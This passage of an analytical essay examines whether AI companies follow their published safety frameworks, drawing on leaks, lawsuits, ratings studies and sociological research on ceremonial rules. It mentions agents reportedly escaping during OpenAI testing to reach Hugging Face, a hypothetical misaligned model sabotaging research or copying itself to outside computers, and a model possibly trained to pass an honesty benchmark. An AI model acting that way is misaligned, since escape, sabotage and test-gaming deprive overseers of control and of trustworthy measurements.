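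OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has channels for raising concerns and has slowed some of its research, but needs to improve faster, according to a Chinese summary by Yang (2026) for the news site DoNews. According to the same summary, employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. In its lawsuit over the break-in, California similarly alleges that warnings were ignored.

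Written warnings are better evidence than recollections, but reporters look for them after a disaster, and at a company with thousands of employees somebody has probably warned about almost everything. The executives' answer is harder to dismiss because, by this account, they cited the release schedule when they could have said that the monitoring was adequate or that the employees had misunderstood it. It is unclear whether better monitoring would have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

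The warning also concerned the testing stage, which a release review can easily miss. OpenAI's framework deals mainly with what must happen before a model's public release, but the models escaped while the company was still testing them.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI pledged to give the work, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date.

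Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it actually had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of it was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute", as Lawfare quotes him, so at least part of the account comes from a named source who spoke soon after the events.

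The two percentages have different bases, however. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, while the reported 1 to 2 percent appears to be a share of everything it had later. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units when it made the pledge, it owed the team 20. If its total then grew to 300 units, those 20 would be 6.7 percent of the total. A team with 1 to 2 percent would have 3 to 6 units, or 15 to 30 percent of what OpenAI had promised.

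On a more generous reading, the 20 units were a total to be used over four years, so the team was due only 5 a year on average and, in this example, might have been roughly on schedule. Few people who heard "20 percent" would have understood it that way, and Murati's reported answer suggests that executives did not rely on this reading either. But OpenAI never published a schedule or a counting method, so outsiders could not have established that it broke the pledge.

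The superalignment team did research and did not approve releases, so denying it resources did not directly bypass a review. Any damage was to the methods that later reviewers would need. Meanwhile, the pledge had helped the company, and Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool". Investors rewarded companies for announcing incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac found they never used. In this case, researchers deciding where to work responded to the announcement.

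In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its privacy and social risk assessments. One former executive said that faster launches with less scrutiny would create higher risks. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. These reviews cover product features such as changes to Instagram, so they have little bearing on how the company tests its AI models for catastrophic risk.

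### The resignations of 2026

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

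Robinson criticizes OpenAI's method more than any single review. The company releases a system, looks for problems and repairs its safeguards, which it calls iterative deployment. In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI laboratories to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, which have several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster.

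This complaint differs from the one about India because OpenAI carried out the procedure and wrote all 12 reports. If Robinson is right, the trouble is closer to means–ends decoupling. He also thinks new rules alone would not be enough. The company's defenders can answer that trial and error found the problems described in OpenAI's own account of its long-running models, and that waiting for certainty would mean never learning how a system behaves in use. That answer works for failures the company can repair afterwards, but Robinson is worried about irreparable ones.

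The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. The resignation drew a lot of attention, partly because Anthropic presents itself as the more careful company. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, Huo (2026) found other researchers who thought the industry was racing ahead while safety measures lagged.

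Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026. Sharma wrote in a resignation letter, quoted in Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026), that "the world is in peril," and not only from AI. Sharma also wrote that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

Neither Coxon's warning nor Sharma's letter is evidence that Anthropic skipped a step in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A person can think that a company follows its policy perfectly and still believe the whole enterprise is too dangerous. Counts of departing safety staff group these different complaints together. For example, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week as Sharma's departure, with an essay in The New York Times objecting to advertising in ChatGPT.

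### Why most of the accounts are about OpenAI

OpenAI appears in these stories far more often than its competitors, but that need not mean it has more problems. A boardroom fight and a lawsuit revealed far more about OpenAI than its rivals have had to disclose. Musk's suit put former OpenAI executives under oath and made internal messages public. No comparable trial has subjected members of Google DeepMind's councils or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer to cross-examination.

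At the OpenAI trial, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified about its safety work, agreed under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach was better than xAI's, TechCrunch reported. She was not describing anything she had seen at xAI. Musk, who runs xAI, admitted that he did not know what "safety cards" are, although the company issues them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. It is hard to see how a safety card could have affected his decision to release a model if he did not know what one was, though his staff may still prepare them carefully.

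Two people from Google DeepMind signed the 2024 open letter about confidentiality agreements. Platformer noted at the time that the signatories called the companies reckless but gave few details. The agreements may have kept them from saying more, or they may have had little to tell.

### How much weight the accounts can bear

The accounts vary more in quality than the headlines about them would suggest.

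| What went wrong | Episode | Best evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review skipped | Bing test in India, 2022 | Microsoft's acknowledgement | Microsoft first denied using an OpenAI model |
| Directors misinformed | GPT-4 features, 2022 | Toner's request for the documents | OpenAI says safety concerns did not lead to Altman's firing |
| Review declared unnecessary | GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati's sworn testimony and Kwon's message | Not a big deal |
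| Reviewers' advice removed | Bard, 2023 | Unnamed sources, partly confirmed by Gennai | Bard was an experiment |
| Tests compressed | GPT-4o, 2024 | Two anonymous employees who agree on the squeeze | No corners cut |
| Warnings overridden | Monitoring during tests, 2026 | Emails that reporters saw | OpenAI takes reports seriously and must improve faster |
| Work starved of resources | Superalignment, 2023–24 | Four unnamed people and Leike's public statement | OpenAI disputes favoring profitable work |

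Murati may be the original source for three accounts of the GPT-4 Turbo episode: Sutskever's memos, McCauley's testimony and Murati's own deposition. Murati gave Sutskever material for the memos, which he sent to other directors in 2023. McCauley, who was on the board, later testified about the episode, according to a trial report republished by Sarkariforms. Kwon's message is the only clearly independent source.

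Many of the witnesses also had a stake in the outcome. Murati runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and Leike went to work for Anthropic. McCauley and Toner lost their board seats when Altman returned. Musk stood to gain from hindering a competitor to xAI, as Khaleej Times noted in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*. These stakes are a reason to look for documents that support the testimony, but not to dismiss it, and OpenAI's denials come from people with a larger stake. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but it was not asked to decide whether Altman had lied about a safety review.

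People who leave and speak out are not a random sample of the staff, because those who were content with the reviews had less reason to resign and almost no reason to contact a reporter. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left, according to a former researcher quoted in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Few of the roughly half who stayed have said publicly what they think.

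Confidentiality agreements distort the sample in the other direction. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and that he was embarrassed by the clause, but anyone who signed had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Current employees have other reasons. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over an alleged leak, and their colleagues will have noticed, whatever the three had done. Readers can't calculate how far the two distortions offset each other.

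Skeptics of the insiders' accounts can fairly point out that the public record contains only one required review that a company admits skipping. That happened in 2022, before the current frameworks existed, and nobody has shown that it caused serious harm. GPT-4 Turbo probably got its review, testers did finish their work on GPT-4o, and the superalignment team was never a required review step. This evidence does not show that AI companies routinely ignore their own procedures, since nobody outside them has a list of the reviews that went as planned.

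Some support for the insiders comes from what the companies have not denied. Google said that its reviewers had no say in launching an experiment, and a member of OpenAI's testing team agreed that a launch date had compressed the tests. The insiders' case is strongest on schedule pressure, which people on both sides of the argument have described at two companies over several years. Their case is weaker on deliberate deception, because most of the evidence is about one man and much of it comes from people who had fallen out with him.

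There is reason to be uneasy about how OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approvals and the India test. They had heard through formal channels that everything was in order. They discovered that approvals were missing because Toner asked for documents, and they learned of the test because an employee happened to speak to McCauley after a meeting.

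## How closely AI companies follow what they publish

Lawsuits that make a company's internal messages public are rare, but anyone can compare what an AI company promised with what it later published. Promises to publish something by a certain date are the easiest to check. xAI, for example, promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to produce a safety framework. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a more complete version in August, six months after its own deadline.

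Outsiders cannot see whether the published documents changed a company's decisions. A company can publish a thorough test report on the promised day whether the results delayed the launch or nobody read them. Governance is substantive only if it affects decisions, so a company could keep every promise to publish and still have ceremonial governance.

### The White House commitments

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, on matters such as testing models, protecting them from theft and researching their risks to society. Apple joined in 2024. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, based on what each company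 had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13.

The companies had committed to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. This included setting up a program to detect insider threats, such as employees who might steal the weights. One indicator gave a company a point if it had published evidence of such a program for its models or AI services. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk program. Google did not, because the researchers found no clear indication that it had one for its Gemini models. IBM sold related services to customers but got no point, because it had not clearly disclosed that it used them when training its own models.

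OpenAI also scored zero. For that score, the researchers cite a 2024 article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", but press reports did not count under their rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, lists "Insider-Risk programs" among the company's security measures. That phrase would probably earn the point today, but OpenAI may already have had the program when it scored zero.

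Wang and colleagues counted a company's silence about a commitment as failure so that each company would control its own score, and because they thought a public promise called for public evidence. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public, so a company could keep the other seven in full and score zero on them. Companies also have good reasons to keep security details secret, although confirming that an insider threat program exists would reveal little that a thief could use.

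Companies automatically received some points for commitments that did not apply to them. A company whose main models did not produce sound or images got all four points for watermarking such content. Palantir, a data analysis company, also got all three points for protecting model weights, because as far as the researchers knew it did not develop frontier models. Automatic points made up half of its total of 14. Wang and colleagues report two average scores for weight security, 17 percent and 22.9 percent, and Palantir's three automatic points account for the difference. By either figure, weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments.

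The scores also depended on judgment. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed 76 percent of the time. With an average score near one half, two people scoring at random would have agreed about 50 percent of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

The indicator closest to substantive governance was whether a company gave its trust and safety team the resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI developer, earned the point for this indicator. Google earned it by describing the ethics reviews and impact assessments its team carried out before launches, without having to show that a review had ever changed a launch.

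### Grading the frameworks themselves

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined how much companies had promised, whereas the White House study checked for evidence that they had kept their promises. For SaferAI, a nonprofit, they graded 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18.

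The last column of the table gives the score of an imaginary framework combining the best commitment any company had made on each criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
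| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards, and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges and audits them, board oversight, risk culture, transparency | 20% | 75% |

The imaginary framework would score 54 percent overall. That is the simple average of the last column, which suggests that the four dimensions count equally.

Governance has the widest gap between the median score and the score a company would get by adopting the best practices found across all 12 companies. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has established models in other industries, while risk analysis for AI may need methods that researchers are still developing. If so, the low governance scores are harder to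 excuse, since companies can copy existing practices such as a bank's internal audit. Risk culture is the hardest part of governance to judge from a framework, because a company can write that its staff feel free to object whether or not they do.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on the companies' frameworks and other evidence, including test results, news reports, court cases and survey answers. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 2026, and a panel of seven outside experts then graded nine companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On governance and accountability, the grades ranged from a B for Anthropic to an F for four companies.

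The panel had evidence beyond the policies themselves, so it could compare some of them with the companies' conduct. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies.

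The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement. These changes also make it harder to measure how well companies keep their word, because a company that replaces a demanding promise with an easy one is more likely to keep it.

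The institute cannot verify what companies report and acknowledges that it has to assume they are truthful. Its grades also cover much more than whether companies keep their promises. A company gains credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

Anthropic's rating depends heavily on the measure. It scored 80 percent on the White House commitments, while SaferAI gave it 34 percent and the institute's panel gave it a C+. These scores are compatible, because a company can document most of what it promised the White House and still have a framework far weaker than a nuclear regulator would accept.

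### OpenAI's coding model

To prove that a company broke its framework, an outsider has to show what the rule required, that the condition for applying it was met, and that the company did not follow it. The Midas Project tried to do this in its February 2026 allegation about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It argued that the model's "High" cybersecurity rating triggered a requirement for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. A misaligned model used by OpenAI's own staff might, for example, sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards in place.

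OpenAI had already written in the system card it published with the model that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. After the allegation, a spokesperson said that indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that the model lacked this ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

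The best evidence on the wording predates the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, said that a "High" cybersecurity rating "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. So an outsider who read the framework ten months before anything depended on this clause leaned toward The Midas Project's interpretation but was not certain of it. OpenAI's claim that the clause is ambiguous is plausible, although OpenAI wrote the clause.

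OpenAI's case is weaker on whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its 2025 revision of the framework listed long-range autonomy among the areas where it was still developing evaluations. OpenAI's reading of the rule therefore made the safeguards depend on an ability it could not measure properly.

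OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It had no definitive proof that the model reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as "High" because it could not rule this out. For long-range autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. Yet according to the system card, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. This is evidence that the model could work for a long time, but it does not prove that the model could have worked alone, because the card does not specify how much the testers helped it.

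OpenAI nearly conceded that it lacked the safeguards. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, which its framework requires when safeguards are needed. So if The Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI probably broke its framework.

No authority has publicly decided who is right. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. That seems right even if OpenAI is telling the truth about what it meant, because the company explained its interpretation only in the report that accompanied the release.

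A similar disagreement followed in July over a model that OpenAI was using internally. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the framework's criteria for "Critical" cybersecurity capability and asked whether OpenAI disputed this.

### Google's Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promised evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

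The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the updated Deep Think. Gallagher, writing for the group, reports that a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that the public used the new model for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one.

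This is the accuser's account, and the inference about the new model is plausible but unproven. That inference may matter less than it seems, because the promise also covered updates. Google would have owed an evaluation even if Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, provided the improvement was "material". More than doubling a score looks material in the ordinary sense. But Google could reply that better performance on puzzles does not mean a model is better at helping with weapons, and the quoted words set no numerical threshold.

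In the words Gallagher quotes, Google also promised an evaluation but did not promise to publish it. Google may have kept that promise by running the further tests before the launch, but the public record would look much the same if it had run them afterwards or not at all. The case against OpenAI is stronger because OpenAI described its own monitoring in enough detail for critics to use, while Google revealed less.

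### Numbers and discretion

Most frameworks leave room for disputes like these. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. With wording like "may consider", a company can comply by considering a pause, even if it decides against one.

A numerical limit makes it easier to tell whether a company has met a condition, but the company can still argue about where the limit applies. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. xAI may have made its models more honest, or it may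 have trained this one to pass the test, and the score alone doesn't show which.

A company can interpret its policy in favor of a release without acting in bad faith, because the staff who decide whether a vague condition applies know which answer would delay the product. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

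### What the ratings reward

A company could raise its SaferAI score without making anything safer. If the median company copied the strongest commitment any rival had made on each criterion, its score would rise from 18 to 54 percent, even if it tested and launched its models exactly as before. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. But if investors or regulators relied on the scores, they would repeat the mistake of judges who accepted a grievance procedure without asking whether it worked. Companies would then have a reason to hire people who write good frameworks, even if they hired nobody to carry them out.

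Ratings can also discourage candor. Only OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute how its external testing related to internal use. It disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers urged it to evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. That is good advice, but companies that had not disclosed this information did not receive the same criticism.

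Withdrawing a promise also did little harm to Anthropic's grades. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework and kept its overall C+ from December 2025. These grades are defensible if its framework remained the best available, but they give a company little reason to keep a promise that its rivals have never made.

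There is still a good argument for ratings. They reward specific promises, and it is easier to tell when a company breaks a specific promise. They may also lead companies to disclose information that would otherwise stay private. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in its December 2025 edition. None of these studies tests whether ratings make companies safer or only improve their paperwork, so the danger that ratings encourage ceremonial governance is a reasonable inference rather than a finding.

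Wang and colleagues recommend asking companies for something harder to copy than a policy. For example, six months after making a commitment, a company could publish what it had done and whether it would have acted differently without the commitment. Companies would write these reports themselves and would have every reason to make themselves look good, but employees and journalists could check a specific claim, such as that a commitment had delayed a particular model by three weeks.

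## How ceremonial structures become binding

Some structures that begin as ceremony later constrain what people do, a change that sociologists call recoupling. Studies of government agencies, schools and industrial plants point to five ways this can happen: staff who believe in the structure gain power, a new leader enforces it, outsiders start to watch what people do, other groups hold the organization to its promises, or somebody measures the results. Several often happen at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered.

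### Staff who believed in the system

András Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, studied a government agency in a post-Communist country that had adopted a formal system for allocating its budget, while its older managers went on dividing the money by their own judgment. To keep up the appearance of using the system, the agency hired staff who could run it. These staff came to believe in the system, and as they gained power, the agency began using it to allocate money.

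The older managers had hired the people who ended their way of working. They might have avoided this by hiring staff with no interest in budgeting methods, but such staff would probably have been bad at keeping up the appearance.

In *The Struggle for Water* (1998), the sociologist Wendy Espeland described a similar change at the US Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams. Its engineers had long wanted to build the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded much of a Yavapai reservation. A new federal law required agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects, and the bureau brought in specialists to do so. The specialists developed a procedure for comparing the dam with its alternatives, and they became committed to that procedure. In 1981 the government chose a plan without the dam. The Yavapai had also campaigned hard against the dam, so the procedure may not have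 been decisive.

Companies may not hire staff who believe in a policy until outsiders press them to. According to research by Erin Kelly and Frank Dobbin, summarized in *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct* (Egels-Zandén, 2014), American employers at first responded to antidiscrimination law ceremonially, then hired specialists when federal enforcement grew stronger. Over time, these specialists brought practice closer to policy. In Edelman's less flattering account of the same profession, personnel managers also turned legal ideals into management goals. Committed staff will make a structure binding in the form they believe in, which may not be the form lawmakers intended.

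The evidence for this route comes mainly from detailed histories of a few organizations. These histories explain well how a group gained influence, but they cannot show how often this happens. Many believers never gain influence. For example, the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed at technology companies were sincere, but most of them could not delay a launch.

### A principal who enforced the rules

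A leader can close the gap between policy and practice much faster. In *The Myth Incarnate*, Tim Hallett (2010) observed an American elementary school that was officially committed to accountability but largely let teachers run their classrooms as they liked. As outside pressure for accountability increased, the school got a new principal, who took the commitment literally. She monitored classrooms and tried to make teachers' work more uniform.

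Practice did move closer to policy, and the result was turmoil. Teachers lost the routines that had given their work meaning and no longer knew what to expect. Many turned against the principal and organized to resist her. To the teachers, the unwritten understanding that they could ignore the rule had been part of the job they accepted, so the principal was doing more than enforcing an old rule.

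Hallett's study is strong evidence that a leader can make a nominal rule binding, and that doing so can cause harm. It is much weaker evidence that the leader was the main reason the rule became binding, because outside pressure was rising at the same time. The study does not show that the pupils learned more.

Other principals avoided such conflict by bringing back some of the ceremony. Duncan and Everitt (2022), in *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations*, examined how principals carried out state-required evaluations. To spare teachers stress, principals often let them put on a "dog and pony show", and sometimes helped. The teacher taught a lesson that followed district policy while the evaluator watched, then went back to teaching in the usual way. Anyone who read the evaluations would have concluded that the policy was in force, but these teachers followed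 it only during the observed lesson.

### Closer audits at Chinese toy factories

The best before-and-after account of outside surveillance comes from toy factories in southern China. In 2004, Egels-Zandén examined nine suppliers that three Swedish toy retailers had picked as their best. The retailers' codes of conduct set standards for pay, hours and safety, but many suppliers faked compliance for auditors. They told workers what to say, paid them for correct answers, hid part of the workforce during audits and forged time cards.

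Egels-Zandén returned to four of the suppliers in 2009. In each round, local interviewers questioned more than 100 workers outside the factories, without telling management. They asked about eight standards, all of which were also part of Chinese labor law.

| Standard | Suppliers breaking it in 2004 (of 4) | Suppliers breaking it in 2009 (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on working hours | 4 | 4 |
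| At most six working days a week | 4 | 0 |
| Minimum wage | 3 | 0 |
| Extra pay for overtime | 2 | 0 |
| Health and safety training | 4 | 0 |
| No workers under 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Employment contract | 1 | 0 |
| Accident and pension insurance | 3 | 2 |

Violations across the four suppliers fell from 21 out of a possible 32 to 6. Over the same period, the minimum wage rose from about €40 a month to about €100, so the suppliers were complying with a harder standard. Even working hours fell. In 2004, workers commonly worked 80 to 100 hours a week in the busy season. By 2009, they worked about 63 to 66 hours at three suppliers and at most 76 at the fourth.

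The largest retailer, Top Toy, had doubled its auditing staff. The toy industry had set up a joint auditing program, ICTI CARE, and all four suppliers had passed its audits. Many retailers had committed to buying only from factories in the program, so it was harder for a supplier to escape by finding a more lenient customer. Auditors had also come to expect cheating, and buyers often punished a supplier more severely for deceiving them than for breaking the code. A factory that worked its staff too long therefore had a reason to admit it.

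The suppliers kept breaking the limits on hours because their customers wanted them to obey those limits and also meet delivery dates that required overtime. Buyers changed orders late and fined factories that missed a delivery date, and managers said buyers preferred the deadline when it conflicted with the code. Better auditing could detect the overtime but did not address its cause.

Cheating did not disappear either. One supplier that had been honest in 2004 was forging time cards in 2009, and some workers wore protective equipment only during audits. One factory also reported the organization that conducted the 2009 interviews to the Chinese authorities, who searched its office and threatened to close it.

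It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the audits, because there was no comparison group of unaudited factories. Chinese labor law had also become stricter, the region was short of workers, and workers knew more about their rights, partly through the internet. A factory losing ten workers a day, as one of these reportedly was, has to treat people better whether or not anyone inspects it. Egels-Zandén calls this "accidental" recoupling and considers it part of the explanation.

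Another problem is that the factories the study was able to follow up may have been the ones most willing to change. The number of toy factories in China fell from about 10,000 to between 3,500 and 4,000 over the same five years, and the study could not follow up five of the original nine suppliers, partly because retailers switched to others. *The portrayal of effectiveness of supplier codes of conduct in improving labor conditions* (Vandenbroucke, 2024), a later review, identified a range of factors that help such codes work, which fits the idea that audits are effective only under some conditions.

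The managers and staff showed few signs of coming to believe in the codes. If these factories complied because of outside pressure, their practice could slip again once the auditors lost interest. Tilcsik's agency was different because the people who wanted the system to work were now on its staff.

### Polluters that promised to police themselves

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly, correct them and take steps to prevent a repeat. A company that uses this policy is in effect promising to regulate itself, though it might only want the smaller fine.

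Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when promises to self-regulate led to better compliance, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

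Surveillance and threats therefore had opposite associations with keeping the promise, even though both let a regulator put pressure on a company. Short and Toffel explain this through motivation. A manager who volunteers to do better may feel bound by the commitment, while one who signs to escape a threat has what they wanted once the threat is gone. Regular inspections avoid this problem because they continue after the promise and reassure the manager that competitors aren't getting away with doing less.

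A simpler explanation is that facilities that promised without being threatened were already more willing to comply. The study was not an experiment, so it cannot rule this out, but the practical advice would be similar either way. A regulator should trust a promise more if it was made without a threat, but should still keep inspecting.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the same two researchers found that regulators shifted inspections away from facilities that had reported their own violations. The researchers thought this was justified because these facilities had improved their compliance and environmental performance. But if close surveillance helps make a promise binding, rewarding the promise with fewer inspections may weaken it.

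Outside surveillance has stronger support than the other four routes because a study of many facilities and a close look at a few factories had similar findings. But Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement, and the facilities with the worst records, which most needed to change, were the least likely to keep a promise to do so. The result may also depend on having something to inspect, such as equipment and emissions records.

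### Whether insincere promises bind later

A company may say things it does not mean and then have to live up to them. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that when a company announces ideals it does not yet meet, the gap between words and conduct can help to bring about change. If critics condemned every such gap as hypocrisy, companies would announce only what they were already doing.

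Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert (2012) called a gradual version of this process "creeping commitment". They studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that finance large projects such as dams and pipelines. A bank might adopt the standard for its reputation. It then has to explain its loans in the standard's terms, and campaigners quote those terms back when a project goes wrong. Each explanation makes it more awkward for the bank to say that the standard never mattered.

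Managers at a Chinese toy factory coached workers on how to answer auditors' questions, and in doing so unintentionally taught them their rights. The workers then asked for better conditions. "It becomes real if a company fakes [it for] a long time," the owner told two researchers, whom Egels-Zandén quotes.

In *Beyond decoupling*, Bartley and Egels-Zandén (2016) looked at Indonesian clothing and shoe factories where unions had learned to use foreign buyers' codes of conduct as leverage. A union in a dispute with a factory can point to the standards that the factory's customers claim to uphold, which gives the manager a reason to settle before the customers hear about the dispute. They call the result "contingent coupling", in which the gap between symbol and practice shrinks when circumstances allow.

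Factories whose buyers had such codes tended to have better collective agreements, and their managers were more likely to respond to union grievances in good faith, according to *Beyond Decoupling*, Harvard Business School's summary of the study for managers. The codes did not necessarily cause the difference, because union representatives rated the agreements and buyers with codes may have chosen better-run factories. All these factories also already had unions, and the codes might have done nothing for workers who had nobody to invoke them on their behalf.

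The opposing view is that talk replaces action. Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organization theorist, argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that an organization facing conflicting demands can satisfy some people with what it says and others with what it does. On this view, announcing one action makes it easier to do the opposite, because people who might have objected feel heard. The unused incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied support his view.

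Promises from above may also affect whether people organize for themselves. In *Do promises of support from distant buyers bolster or undermine local demands*, Lupo and Bartley (2026) surveyed workers and managers at 96 Indonesian clothing factories about how to improve conditions during the pandemic. They conclude that buyers' initiatives could hinder grassroots mobilization in some circumstances. The survey measured people's views of different paths to reform, so it does not show that workers stopped organizing.

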